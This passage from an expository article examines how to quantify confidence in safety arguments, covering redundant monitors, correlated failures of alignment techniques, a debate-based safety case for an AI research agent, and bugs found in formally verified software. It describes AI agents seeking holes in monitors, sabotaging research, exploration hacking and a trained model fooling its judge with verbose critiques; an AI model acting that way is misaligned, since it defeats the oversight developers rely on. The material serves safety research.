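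Less extreme beliefs give less dramatic results. In one case, verification alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, testing alone leaves 0.074, and the two together leave 0.062. Multiplying the two separate doubts would have given 0.009. In a more favourable case, verification and testing each leave 0.12 alone and 0.045 together, a reduction of almost two thirds. But here the expert's probability that the specification and the oracle are both wrong is 0.10, less than the 0.175 that independence would imply. That is optimistic, because engineers often derive the specification and the oracle from the same documents.

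In the model, a successful verification can also slightly reduce confidence in a system that has passed its tests, if the expert thinks the specification and the oracle are very likely to be wrong together. In one testing example, confidence in the claim falls from 0.996 to 0.668 after 17,921 tests without a failure, because the expert begins to suspect that the oracle is missing failures. The probability of a bad oracle rises from under 1% to about 47%. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts would reason like this, but it doesn't seem absurd, since a perfect test record can make reviewers of an AI model suspicious in the same way.

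Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, make the independence of two lines of evidence, or legs, a side-claim that a reviewer has to examine. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, automated code analysis gives 90%, and together they give 99.5% if they are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply by 90%, their confidence that the legs are independent enough, and get 89.5%. They conclude that a second leg adds little if its independence is in doubt. But 89.5% is lower than the 95% from testing alone, and adding a supporting leg of this kind should not reduce confidence. The multiplication assumes that neither leg provides any support if they are not independent. In that case testing still gives 95%, so the flawed-argument formula gives 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%.

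### A component that might be perfect

Physical safety systems often use redundancy in the same way as argument legs. A reactor might have two shutdown channels, A and B, either of which can stop it. Engineers can't calculate the chance that both fail by multiplying the two failure rates, because some situations are hard for both channels. If B fails in a particular situation, that situation is probably a hard one, so A is more likely to fail too.

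Rushby, in *Architecture, Arguments, and Confidence*, presents a way around this that he developed with Bev Littlewood. It applies if B is simple enough that engineers can hope it is perfect, meaning that it will never fail. Let *p*A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and *p*B the probability that B is imperfect. The derivation is short:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail.
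2. A perfect B never fails, so the system fails only if A fails and B is imperfect.
3. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.
4. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about B. It carries no information about whether A fails on this particular demand, so the two probabilities multiply.

P(system fails) ≤ *p*A × *p*B

Nobody knows *p*A and *p*B exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. Rushby therefore adds a third number, *C*, for the estimated probability of a problem shared by both channels, such as misunderstood requirements, and assumes that any such problem makes both fail. The risk is then roughly *C* + PA × PB, where PA and PB are the assessor's average estimates. He uses 0.001 for PA, supported by testing, 0.001 for PB, supported by machine-checked verification, and 0.00001 for *C*, based on customary limits on such claims. The result is 0.000011,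 or 1.1 failures per 100,000 demands.

Here the proof greatly reduces the risk, since channel A alone would fail about ninety times as often. But ten elevenths of the remaining risk comes from *C*, the part that rests on judgement. If a much better proof reduced PB to one in a million, the total would fall only from 1.1 to 1.0 in 100,000. Rushby therefore concludes that most of B's one in 1,000 allowance should go to mistakes in writing the claims down formally, and that it is enough for the theorem prover to have a one in 10,000 chance of being unsound.

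The same reasoning applies to a monitor that watches a complex system and raises an alarm. A second channel or a monitor can also act when it shouldn't, and a proof may not help with that. Rushby thinks these false alarms depend more on which properties engineers choose to monitor than on whether the monitor is correct. For example, the invoice program would block a genuine payment of $12,000 even when working as specified.

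Step 4 looks shaky for an AI agent because it assumes that a hole in B has no effect on whether A fails. An agent that can search for holes may misbehave because it has found one. A cautious assessor would then assume that A always fails when B is imperfect, which leaves a risk of about *C* + PB, or one in 1,000 on Rushby's figures. That bound doesn't depend on trusting the agent, but "perfect" must now also mean that the agent has no way around B, which a proof about B's code does not establish.

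### Safety techniques that fail together

AI developers often describe their approach as defence in depth, in which several imperfect protections back each other up. Dung and Mai (2025) calculate in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that ten techniques, each with a 0.1 probability of failure, would all fail with probability one in ten billion if their failures were independent. If the failures were perfectly correlated, the probability would be 0.1.

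To see which end of this range is closer to the truth, Dung and Mai examined whether each of seven techniques for making models behave as intended could fail under seven conditions. Three of the cheapest techniques share almost all of their failure conditions. In the first, people rate a model's outputs and training steers it towards what they prefer; in the second, an AI does the rating; and in the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three could fail if, for example, a model learned early in training to fake good behaviour, or if judging an answer were no easier than producing it.

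Other pairs look better, including AI debate and representation engineering. In debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and adjusts a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai think the two together would cover nearly all seven conditions. Both could still fail if the model generalised from its training in a dangerous way.

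Debate is also the technique here backed by a theorem, which shows that under idealised assumptions an honest debater can win even against a much stronger opponent. Dung and Mai take this as a reason to think that debate would expose a model faking good behaviour. They still list debate as vulnerable to collusion between the debaters and to judges who can't follow the argument, so the theorem addresses only one of several ways debate could fail.

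Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It relies more on argument than experiment, and it records whether a technique could fail under a condition, but not how likely that condition is. Two techniques that share seven unlikely failure conditions might be safer together than two that share one likely condition. The analysis gives reasons not to multiply the failure rates of today's cheap techniques, but it can't provide a joint failure rate to use instead.

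### Disputes over the numbers

Graydon and Holloway tested twelve published methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. They changed the inventors' own examples and checked whether the results changed sensibly. Every method could give implausible results. In one example, the argument that a system was safe relied on its list of hazards being complete. When they cut confidence that the list was complete from 85% to 0.01%, confidence in safety fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

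Averaging confidences caused other failures. Two sub-claims with confidences of 95% and 50% have an average of 72.5%. If someone splits the first into ten smaller sub-claims, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9% without any new evidence about the system.

Rushby blamed the results on methods that treat a safety case as a collection of evidence and ignore the logic of the argument. He proposed using probability to weigh evidence and logic to get from accepted premises to the conclusion. He also argued that nobody can quantify the gap in an inductive step, because the writers would have added anything they knew was missing as a premise, and they can't estimate what they don't know about.

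Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021) offered a different diagnosis in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*. Many of the methods require an estimate of how likely the conclusion is when a premise is false, which is hard to make and can keep confidence high even when a crucial premise fails. Their method avoids this estimate by calculating only a lower limit on confidence, and they report that it behaves as expected on Graydon and Holloway's modified examples. A lower limit is sensible for a claim of safety, but Ord and colleagues need the estimate, because their total risk depends on how likely a catastrophe is if the argument fails.

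Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend summing doubts or multiplying confidences for general use, since both give very low figures for large arguments and largely ignore their structure. They choose a formula according to how the sub-claims relate to each other. Three sub-claims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 can then give very different results:

| How the sub-claims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the parent claim |
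|---|---|---|
| All must hold, with no assumption about dependence | Sum of doubts | 0.55 |
| All must hold, and they are independent | Product of confidences | 0.61 |
| All must hold, and each makes the next more likely | Product of conditional confidences | 0.76 |
| Each covers an equal and separate share of the possible problems | Average | 0.85 |
| One covers every problem that the others cover | Highest confidence | 0.90 |
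| Each addresses the whole claim, independently | Product of doubts | 0.997 |

The invoice argument belongs in the first three rows because the firm needs all of the argument's premises to hold. Mistakenly averaging the firm's confidence in each premise would give 0.88, which is higher than its confidence in the weakest one.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply to Graydon and Holloway that reviewers should calculate confidence only after judging the argument logically sound. Nobody would accept a hazard list with 0.01% confidence, so reviewers would never reach the calculation. Even if they did, Bloomfield and Rushby's formula multiplies by confidence in the list and gives 0.009%. They consider the example of splitting a sub-claim contrived, because a tenth of a test campaign deserves less confidence than the whole.

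Bloomfield and Rushby's reply about the hazard list is convincing, but their approach still relies on people choosing the right formula, and their own example shows how easily that can go wrong. They average confidences of 97%, 99% and 92% in three sub-claims (that the software passed its tests, that the specification is correct and that the test oracle is correct) to get 96% confidence that the software is correct. If the argument needs all three, the guaranteed figure is only 88%. They acknowledge that the sub-claims depend on each other and then model the dependencies, which gives 99.5%, but they say the model's input probabilities were "plucked from the air".

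Practitioners seem wary of such numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite interviews in which engineers doubted that a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number". They also recall that before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on quantitative risk estimates while engineers worried about how seals would behave in the cold. Verbal estimates can also cause problems, and they mention that officials read the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion.

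The invoice firm's figures are also guesses, so the 0.699 shouldn't be trusted to three decimal places. The figures are more useful for deciding what to do next. When the doubts are added up, the clerks add more confidence than the proof if they remove more than 0.049 of doubt about the number of wrong payments. The firm can compare the two without agreeing on how confident to be in the top claim.

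## What does a mixed argument for an AI system look like?

The invoice firm's argument combines one proof with three premises that rest on testing or judgement. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines an argument with the same mixture for a far more capable system, an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The paper, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, sets out what a developer would have to show before trusting the agent with this work. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues describe it as the first safety case sketch whose central evidence is theory about a training method rather than test results.

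The agent does AI research, and the danger is that it sabotages the work, for example by inventing results. It runs in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it work for perhaps 12 hours on a task that would take one or two weeks of human labour, collect something like a research paper, and reset the datacentre. A second copy, the oracle, chats with developers but cannot run code, and would need its own similar argument.

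### Training by debate

Buhl and colleagues assume the agent is slightly better than people at this work, so developers can't train it simply by checking its answers and rewarding the good ones. In debate training, a second copy of the model argues against the first copy's answer, a judge picks a winner, and the winner gets the reward. The debaters examine only part of a long argument. They pick one disputed subclaim, break it into smaller ones, pick again, and stop at a question simple enough for a person to answer. Buhl and colleagues compare this to a game of Go, which follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible moves. If both players are strong, the result is still evidence about which moves were best.

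Training continues while the company uses the agent. Further debates assess its latest actions, and the developers regularly retrain it on the results. A "checker" copy also debates each finished paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

### The four claims

The case rests on four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium, meaning that neither debater could gain much by changing how it plays.
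2. In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′.
3. During use, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. An agent with an error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Each claim breaks down into sub-claims with very different kinds of support. In the table, M is an ideal debate that would explore every argument and counterargument and put every branch before a judge. M would take far too many resources to run.

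| Claim | Sub-claim | Support in the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | Efficient debaters that play at an equilibrium exist | Proof |
| Equilibrium | Training has stopped improving the debaters | Observation: gains shrink and outputs look reasonable |
| Equilibrium | Training can find the right equilibrium in a realistic time | Weak evidence from a result about simpler games |
| Equilibrium | The main thing that could go wrong is exploration hacking | Blank; the authors call it "mostly a hunch" |
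| Equilibrium | Exploration hacking has not happened | Exploration guarantees, which do not yet exist |
| Few errors | The agent's answers nearly match those of M | Proof |
| Few errors | The structure of M leads to the truth | Theoretical arguments |
| Few errors | The judges are competent | Trial debates, and tests of the simulated judge |
| Few errors | Small disturbances do not change M's answer | Blank |
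| Errors do not grow | Retraining keeps up with changes in use | Checks that developers set it up correctly |
| Few errors are tolerable | Sabotage takes many bad actions | Judgement, through threat modelling |
| Few errors are tolerable | The agent cannot take that many in one run | Calculation |

Both proofs show what good players of the game would do. They don't show whether a particular training run produced good players or whether M's answers are true.

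The claim that errors do not grow draws on a mathematical result about low-stakes settings, in which a few bad decisions can do only limited damage. Suppose a single decision can cause a loss of at most *L*, and developers retrain every *k* decisions. If the reward signal were perfect, the total loss over *T* decisions, compared with a system that always did what its developers wanted, would grow at most in proportion to *Lk*√*T*, so the average loss per decision would shrink. But debate gives an imperfect signal, so Buhl and colleagues add a second term, *Lε′T*, which grows with every decision however often the developers retrain. The case holds only if *L* stays small.

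The calculation in the last row needs a claim about how errors spread across runs, as well as an error rate. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, its error rate is 1%, and sabotage requires 50 bad actions. The agent would take ten bad actions in an average run. If the errors were independent, 50 in one run would be practically impossible. But an agent that behaved perfectly in four runs out of five and took 50 bad actions in the fifth would have the same average. The error rate alone therefore guarantees only that sabotage fails in at least 80% of runs. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about the errors that remain, and retraining might correct the agent partway through a run, but the case still needs the claim about how errors spread.

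### Obfuscated arguments

Early theory about debate assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. If they played perfectly and could cross-examine each other, they could lead a judge with limited time to the right answer on a very large class of problems, including some whose solutions would take exponentially long to check. Real models have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit that limit.

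Suppose a debater, Alice, claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of these claims is false. Her opponent, Bob, knows this but has to say which one. If he guesses, she divides the range he picked into 100 smaller ones, and he has to guess again. This is called an obfuscated argument. Both sides know it contains a flaw, but neither can find it.

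Buhl and colleagues built their sketch around a new game, prover-estimator debate, that Irving, one of the sketch's authors, and other researchers published later in 2025. It lets Bob express doubt without locating the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her answer into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, states whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim into smaller ones.
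4. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller subclaims. If they imply a different figure from the one he gave before, and Alice predicted the direction of the change, she gains and he loses. If she predicted the wrong direction, she loses.
5. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's figures.

The stakes rise by a fixed factor each round, so an honest Alice who eventually catches Bob out gains more than she lost in earlier rounds.

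In the prime number example, Bob can assign 99% probability to each of the 100 claims. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will almost certainly pick a range without one. Bob's probability for that claim is only one percentage point too low, so she gains almost nothing. If she repeats the trick, his error shrinks to about a hundredth of a percentage point.

### The theorem and its conditions

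The first half of the theorem, completeness, is that Alice can win by being honest. If she knows the right answer to every subclaim and her breakdown of the question is stable (defined below), she can earn an average of at least (1 − *ε*)/*n*, however powerful Bob is. Here *n* is the length of the question in bits, and *ε* is a small number that also sets how stable the breakdown has to be.

Soundness means that lying doesn't pay. Whatever Alice does, some Bob with moderately more computing power can hold her average payoff to at most

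P(Alice is correct)/*n* + *η*

where *η* is a small allowance. If *ε* is 0.01, an honest Alice can earn at least 0.99/*n*, while one who is wrong on a fifth of questions earns at most 0.80/*n* + *η*. It follows that at an approximate equilibrium Alice answers correctly on more than 1 − 4*ε* of questions, or 96%.

The theorem's conditions are strict. In the 2025 version, "approximate" means that neither player could gain more than about *ε*/2*n* by playing differently. For a question of a million bits, roughly the length of a long report, that limit is five billionths, in a game whose last round is worth up to 1. The sketch's evidence for convergence is that gains from training are shrinking and outputs look reasonable, but neither observation is precise enough to reveal a difference that small. Alice's knowledge and the stability of her breakdown can each fail on at most 2.5 questions in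 a billion. The guarantee might hold under looser conditions, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

The computation Bob needs also grows quickly. The equilibrium result requires *η* to shrink in proportion to 1/*n*, and the upper bound on his computation then grows slightly faster than *n*³. The bound also includes a factor of 2^(2*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is about a million for ten subclaims and a trillion for twenty, and the theorem's construction uses hundreds when *ε* is 0.01. A real Bob might need much less computation than this. Still, proving that efficient debaters exist does not show that anyone could train them, and Buhl and colleagues say it is unclear whether practical algorithms could produce them.

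A step in the argument is stable if errors of less than *ε* in Bob's probabilities for the subclaims change the probability of the conclusion by less than half of *ε*. With *ε* at 0.1, the limit is 0.05. Suppose a conclusion needs all of ten subclaims, all of them are true, and Bob puts each at 0.95. He then puts the conclusion at about 0.60 when it should be 1, so the step is unstable. Bob is badly wrong about the conclusion, but Alice can only point to an error of 0.05 in each subclaim. Now suppose the conclusion follows if at least two of three independent pieces of evidence are right, all three are right, and Bob puts each at 0.9. His probability for the conclusion is off by only 0.028, so the step is stable.

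Soundness doesn't require stability. If a breakdown is unstable, an honest Alice may fail to earn her reward and the game gives no answer, which makes it less useful but not less safe. The designers also prove that any question has a stable breakdown if enough independent evidence supports every human judgement it requires. But a developer who relied on this result would need to know that the evidence is independent, and could not establish that by asking the judges. The testers and verifiers in Littlewood and Wright's model had the same difficulty.

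### The correction of July 2026

In July 2026 the designers corrected an error in the main theorem, whose 2025 version defined stability by conditional instead of marginal probabilities. A conditional probability takes the answers to other subclaims as given, while a marginal probability averages over them. In the prime number example, Bob's marginal probability that the last range contains no factor is 99%. His conditional probability, given that the other 99 ranges contain none, is zero, because he is sure that a factor exists somewhere.

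If each of Bob's conditional probabilities for the three pieces of evidence is within 0.1 of the truth, his errors are nearly independent, and the conclusion can be off by at most 0.028. If only the marginal probabilities are within 0.1, all three pieces can be wrong together a tenth of the time, in which case the conclusion is off by 0.1, twice the limit. A stability condition that has to allow for such shared errors is much harder to meet.

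A developer who relied on the 2025 theorem would have used its proof to support the claim that "the agent's answers nearly match those of M", and reviewers would probably have treated that claim as the safest part of the case. But the proof did not establish the claim under the stated condition. The developer would now have to cite the corrected theorem and repeat any experiments on stability, because a breakdown that passed a test of conditional probabilities might fail a test of marginal ones. The claims about training, judges and deployment would be unaffected.

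This also affects how much confidence a published proof deserves. The invoice firm assigned 0.999 to a program with a machine-checked proof. Irving had used Lean, a program that checks proofs, while working on earlier drafts of the published proof, and the error still reached publication. A complete machine-checked proof would have prevented the error, a theorem that doesn't follow from its stated condition. It would not have shown whether real research questions meet that condition, which is the box Buhl and colleagues left blank.

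### Is the ideal debate right?

Even a flawless theorem would show only that the agent's answers match M's. Buhl and colleagues compare the agent with M because they can't check the agent's answers directly, so they have to support M's accuracy with informal argument.

They give two reasons to doubt its structure. First, some truths may be hard to defend step by step. An experienced researcher may correctly sense that a project will fail but be unable to say why, and an agent with the same sense would lose the debate. The second, more dangerous problem is that a false claim may survive a step-by-step check. Suppose the agent claims that a training method is safe because "every model was tested" and "tested models are safe". If "tested" means an automated check in one subclaim and a month of expert review in the other, judges who see each subclaim separately may accept both. Cross-examination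 would expose the change in meaning, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

M also depends on competent judges. People can't judge every debate, so the sketch uses an AI that simulates human judgement. The simulation has to be close enough to human judgement, which itself has to be accurate enough. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to average out during training, but not systematic ones, such as a bias that the debaters learn to exploit. They consider getting good human input one of the hardest parts of the case.

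Some recent evidence suggests that debate can help people judge more accurately. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran debates on little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. Participants chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate, and about half started with a mistaken belief. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer. Weighted voting among several judges worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

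The improvement is real, but 57.6% is not much better than a coin toss, and the sketch needs judges whose systematic errors are small. The judges' task was harder in one respect than in the sketch, because participants judged a whole debate on an unfamiliar subject, while the sketch gives judges only the simplest questions. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's appeared to fall from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that change may be chance. These models gave their own verdicts rather than imitating a person, so their results are only indirect evidence about the simulated judge.

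*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate on coding and logic problems and found that it helped a weaker judge only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Where debate didn't help, judges checked far less once a critic joined and took its objections on trust.

### Does training lead to honesty?

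The equilibrium claim assumes that training pushes the debaters towards better play. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested something close to this assumption at Google DeepMind. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In the baseline, the judge rewarded solutions it judged correct. The model learned to fool the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong, and the critic earned whatever reward the solver lost.

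With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The gain in peak accuracy is small, and Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak. On questions without known answers, developers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

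However, this worked only because they limited the length of the critic's replies. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues think that hacking the judge is "probably the default result" unless developers restrict the players. In the sketch's terms, training can lead the debaters towards an equilibrium that rewards exploiting the judge. The theorem doesn't exclude this, because it takes the human judgement in the last round as the standard of truth.

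The evidence on extra debate rounds is inconsistent. The theory depends on breaking a question down over many rounds. In the coding and logic experiments, however, a single critique gave most of the benefit, and removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues found that an extra round made up for a weaker judge. The coding and logic experiments involved no training, so more rounds may help only once training has taught the debaters to exploit the judge. All three sets of experiments used simpler games than prover-estimator debate.

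### Exploration guarantees

Exploration hacking happens when a model avoids a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training doesn't reinforce it. To keep a dishonest habit, for example, a model might never try certain strong counterarguments. Training would converge and the debaters would look stable, even though there were better strategies that neither had tried. An exploration guarantee would be evidence that the model hasn't passed up much reward in this way.

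Buhl and colleagues admit they don't know how to guarantee that an agent has not been exploration hacking, but they offer several ideas. Developers could train the critic further while keeping the agent fixed. If the agent's reward hardly fell, that would be evidence against exploration hacking. They could sample many answers from a model they already trust and use the best ones to estimate how much reward a capable model should have found. They could also look inside the network for signs that some extra training data would change the reward sharply.

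Buhl and colleagues think guaranteeing that a model explores thoroughly is more tractable than detecting whether it is secretly scheming, because exploration concerns performance against a definite reward. But the guarantee would help only if the reward is good. If the judge favours long answers, a model that explores thoroughly will discover this sooner. The argument therefore needs both an exploration guarantee and good human input, and the proofs provide neither.

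### The authors' verdict

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". They still think writing it was worthwhile because it identified the missing evidence, and they say it became the basis for the alignment part of their institute's research agenda.

Both judgements seem right. The sketch showed which claims the 2026 experiments bear on, and its category of systematic errors by judges covered the verbose critic. The correction to the theorem affected a condition that the sketch already listed separately, with an empty evidence box beside it. But the claim that exploration hacking is the main danger in training is a guess, and the claim that M has no further problems has the same weakness as a list of hazards.

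A mixed argument is no stronger than its weakest claim, however good its theorem. Buhl and colleagues suggest combining it with other arguments, such as tests of the system's behaviour or evidence from inside the network, which might make a decent safety case possible even if each argument has flaws. But a model that hides strategies during training may also hide them during a behavioural test, so both arguments could fail together. Evidence from inside the network would be a better addition if it didn't depend on what the model revealed.

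## Where have formally verified systems failed?

The error in the 2025 debate theorem was a wrong proof, which seems to be one of the rarer ways for a formal argument to fail. Researchers have searched several pieces of verified software for bugs and found most of them outside the proofs. A system with a proof can fail for five reasons, which the invoice program can illustrate:

- A false assumption: the agent finds a route to the bank that bypasses the program.
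- A wrong specification: engineers cap each payment, but the firm needed a cap on each supplier's total.
- An unverified part: the proof covers the cap but not the code that reads the amount from the invoice, and that code misplaces a decimal point.
- A wrong proof: the theorem doesn't follow from its stated assumptions.
- A faulty checker: the software that checks the proof accepts one it should reject.

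### Three distributed systems

The machines in a distributed system have to act as one even when some of them crash or messages arrive late, twice or never. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They read the code and specifications, guessed where a function might be missing or wrong, and tested their guesses. One of their tools duplicated and reordered network packets, cut disk writes short and returned false operating system errors. They also checked each system for bugs found in the other two or in unverified systems.

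They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols, the rules by which the machines coordinate. Eleven were in or around the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, and nine of these made servers crash or hang. For example, Verdi's servers saved a snapshot of their data after every 1,000 events, but they erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost the data. Another of the eleven was in code generated automatically from a verified program. This code ran out of memory when a recovering server was more than 500,000 requests behind, and the proof did not cover running out of memory.

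Two bugs were in specifications. A client that gets no reply may resend its request, and applications generally expect the servers to carry it out only once. IronFleet's servers did this, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers confirmed the gap but disputed that it was a bug, because they understood their guarantee differently.

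The last three bugs were in the verification tools. When the prover crashed, IronFleet's build program approved any program, even one that asserted something false, because it read only the verifier's first message and the crash was reported in the second. The prover crashed on the researchers' machines because the developers had packaged a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries. Fonseca and colleagues found no fault in the core of a verifier, but their study did not cover it.

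For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The totals aren't comparable, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. Still, finding no protocol bug in the verified systems after eight months of looking is good evidence that the proofs worked. Fonseca and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since a verified component can break a proved property only if the programmers make a mistake and the specification or verifier has a matching one.

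### A fairer contest between compilers

Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, allow a more direct comparison because the same tests can run on all of them. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. A compiler that disagreed with the majority probably had a bug, so they didn't need to know the correct output in advance.

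"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (Yang et al., 2011) describes three years of testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The testing led to more than 325 bug reports to 11 development teams. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One of them was CompCert, most of whose translation steps have machine-checked proofs. Csmith found six wrong-code bugs in CompCert's unverified front end, the stage that reads the source program. In one of them, the compiled program treated −1 as greater than 1. Two further bugs came from CompCert's mathematical model of a processor. The model set no limit on a number that the real processor stores in 16 bits, so CompCert generated instructions containing numbers too large to fit. The assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected these instructions, so no faulty program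 resulted.

Csmith found bugs in the middle stage of every other compiler it tested, where most optimisation happens, but none in CompCert's. CompCert's main developer then extended the proofs to cover some of the front end, partly in response to the reports. By early 2011 the newest version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time. The result doesn't cover all of C, since Csmith did not generate programs with features such as floating-point numbers or strings. But for the features Csmith did cover, Yang and colleagues tested verified and unverified code in the same way, and the verified code was clearly better.

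### What the Wi-Fi proofs left out

When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on a session key. In 2005 researchers proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms who is taking part. Other proofs show that the encryption is secure provided the phone never uses the same nonce (a number meant for a single use, here a packet counter) twice with one key. Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) says the handshake proof "seems to be correct". For 14 years nobody published an attack on the handshake.

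In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed how to break it:

1. The router sends the third message. The phone installs the key, sets its packet counter to zero and replies with the fourth message.
2. An attacker between the two blocks the reply.
3. The router assumes that its message was lost and sends it again.
4. The phone installs the same key again and resets the counter.
5. The phone encrypts new packets with nonces it has already used, so the attacker can decrypt traffic.

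The 2005 theorem is still true because the attacker never learns the key. Vanhoef's *Key Reinstallation Attacks* explains that the proofs did not model when a device should install the key. Each proof covered one component, but the way the components worked together made the encryption proof's assumption false. Devices that followed the standard were vulnerable, while Windows and iOS resisted this version of the attack because they ignored the repeated third message, contrary to the standard. A related attack on another handshake still worked against them.

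Vanhoef and Piessens proposed fixes, arguing informally that they would work, and the standards body adopted a slightly different fix. In 2018 the same two researchers bypassed both. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2*, then built the first formal model detailed enough to contain the attacks. It included repeated messages, a sleep mode that looked irrelevant to security, and an attacker able to exploit a reused nonce. Without countermeasures, the model reproduced the attacks. When the model included some of the countermeasures Vanhoef and Piessens had suggested, an automated prover showed that the keys stay secret. The proof covers the standard's design, not the software in any particular phone.

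### Cryptographic libraries in 2026

Cryptographic software is one of the main uses of formal verification, and verification's record there is disputed as of 2026. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 flaws in libcrux and hpke-rs, two libraries from the company Cryspen. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs.

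Cryspen's Karthikeyan Bhargavan wrote in February that users had found "no bugs" so far in libcrux's verified code. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) also described nine years of use of an older library, HACL*. Its developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the 1,800 lines of supporting code that came with 135,000 lines generated from verified sources.

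Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, replied with *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), which uses "CE Labs" for Cryspen. It identified three errors, two of them in the specification of ML-KEM, an encryption standard meant to resist quantum computers. One was a wrong rounding constant, which made a one-bit zero decompress to 832 instead of 0. The program used the right constant. The proof connecting the program to the specification should have exposed the mismatch, but the build system accepted that proof without checking it. The third error was a lemma (an intermediate theorem) stating that 12-bit numbers fit in one bit, apparently left over from copying. The build system skipped slow proofs by default, and Symbolic Software found no automated test that ran them. Cryspen's documentation nevertheless listed the module containing the lemma as fully verified.

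Symbolic Software is in a dispute with Cryspen, which had blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes. Its post also exaggerates in saying that the faulty specification disagrees with the standard on every input at five compression levels. At the 11-bit level, both formulas turn zero into zero. The main findings still look solid, because the post cites the lines of public code where anyone can check them. Bhargavan's claim about the code is true in a narrow sense, since the program was right in all three cases. But a user who trusted the documentation would have relied on proofs that no computer had checked.

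Other projects report better results. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026), which covers a large verification effort, lists incorrect documentation and missing safety annotations but no previously unknown memory-safety flaws. Existing tests had apparently already caught any such flaws, and the proofs add a guarantee for inputs that nobody tested. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a bug found during verification. A routine that produces random-looking bytes overwrote part of its own output if a call began partway through an eight-byte block. Another team found the same bug independently by comparing implementations, much as Csmith does.

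### Faulty checkers

The failures involving the skipped lemma and IronFleet's build program came from the tooling around a proof checker, which is easy to break and overlook. The translation from code to mathematics is another weak point. Cryspen's tool Hax converts programs into a language in which a computer can check proofs about them. Kobeissi argues in *Verification Facade* (2026) that the resulting verification "covers less than it appears to cover".

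A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes feeding false private values to four toolchains for these proofs. The tests uncovered 13 bugs, seven of which could lead a tool to accept a false claim. These tools check computations instead of theorems, so the count doesn't show how often theorem provers fail, but the bugs suggest that checkers need to be tested on false statements as well as true ones.

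### Sorting the failures

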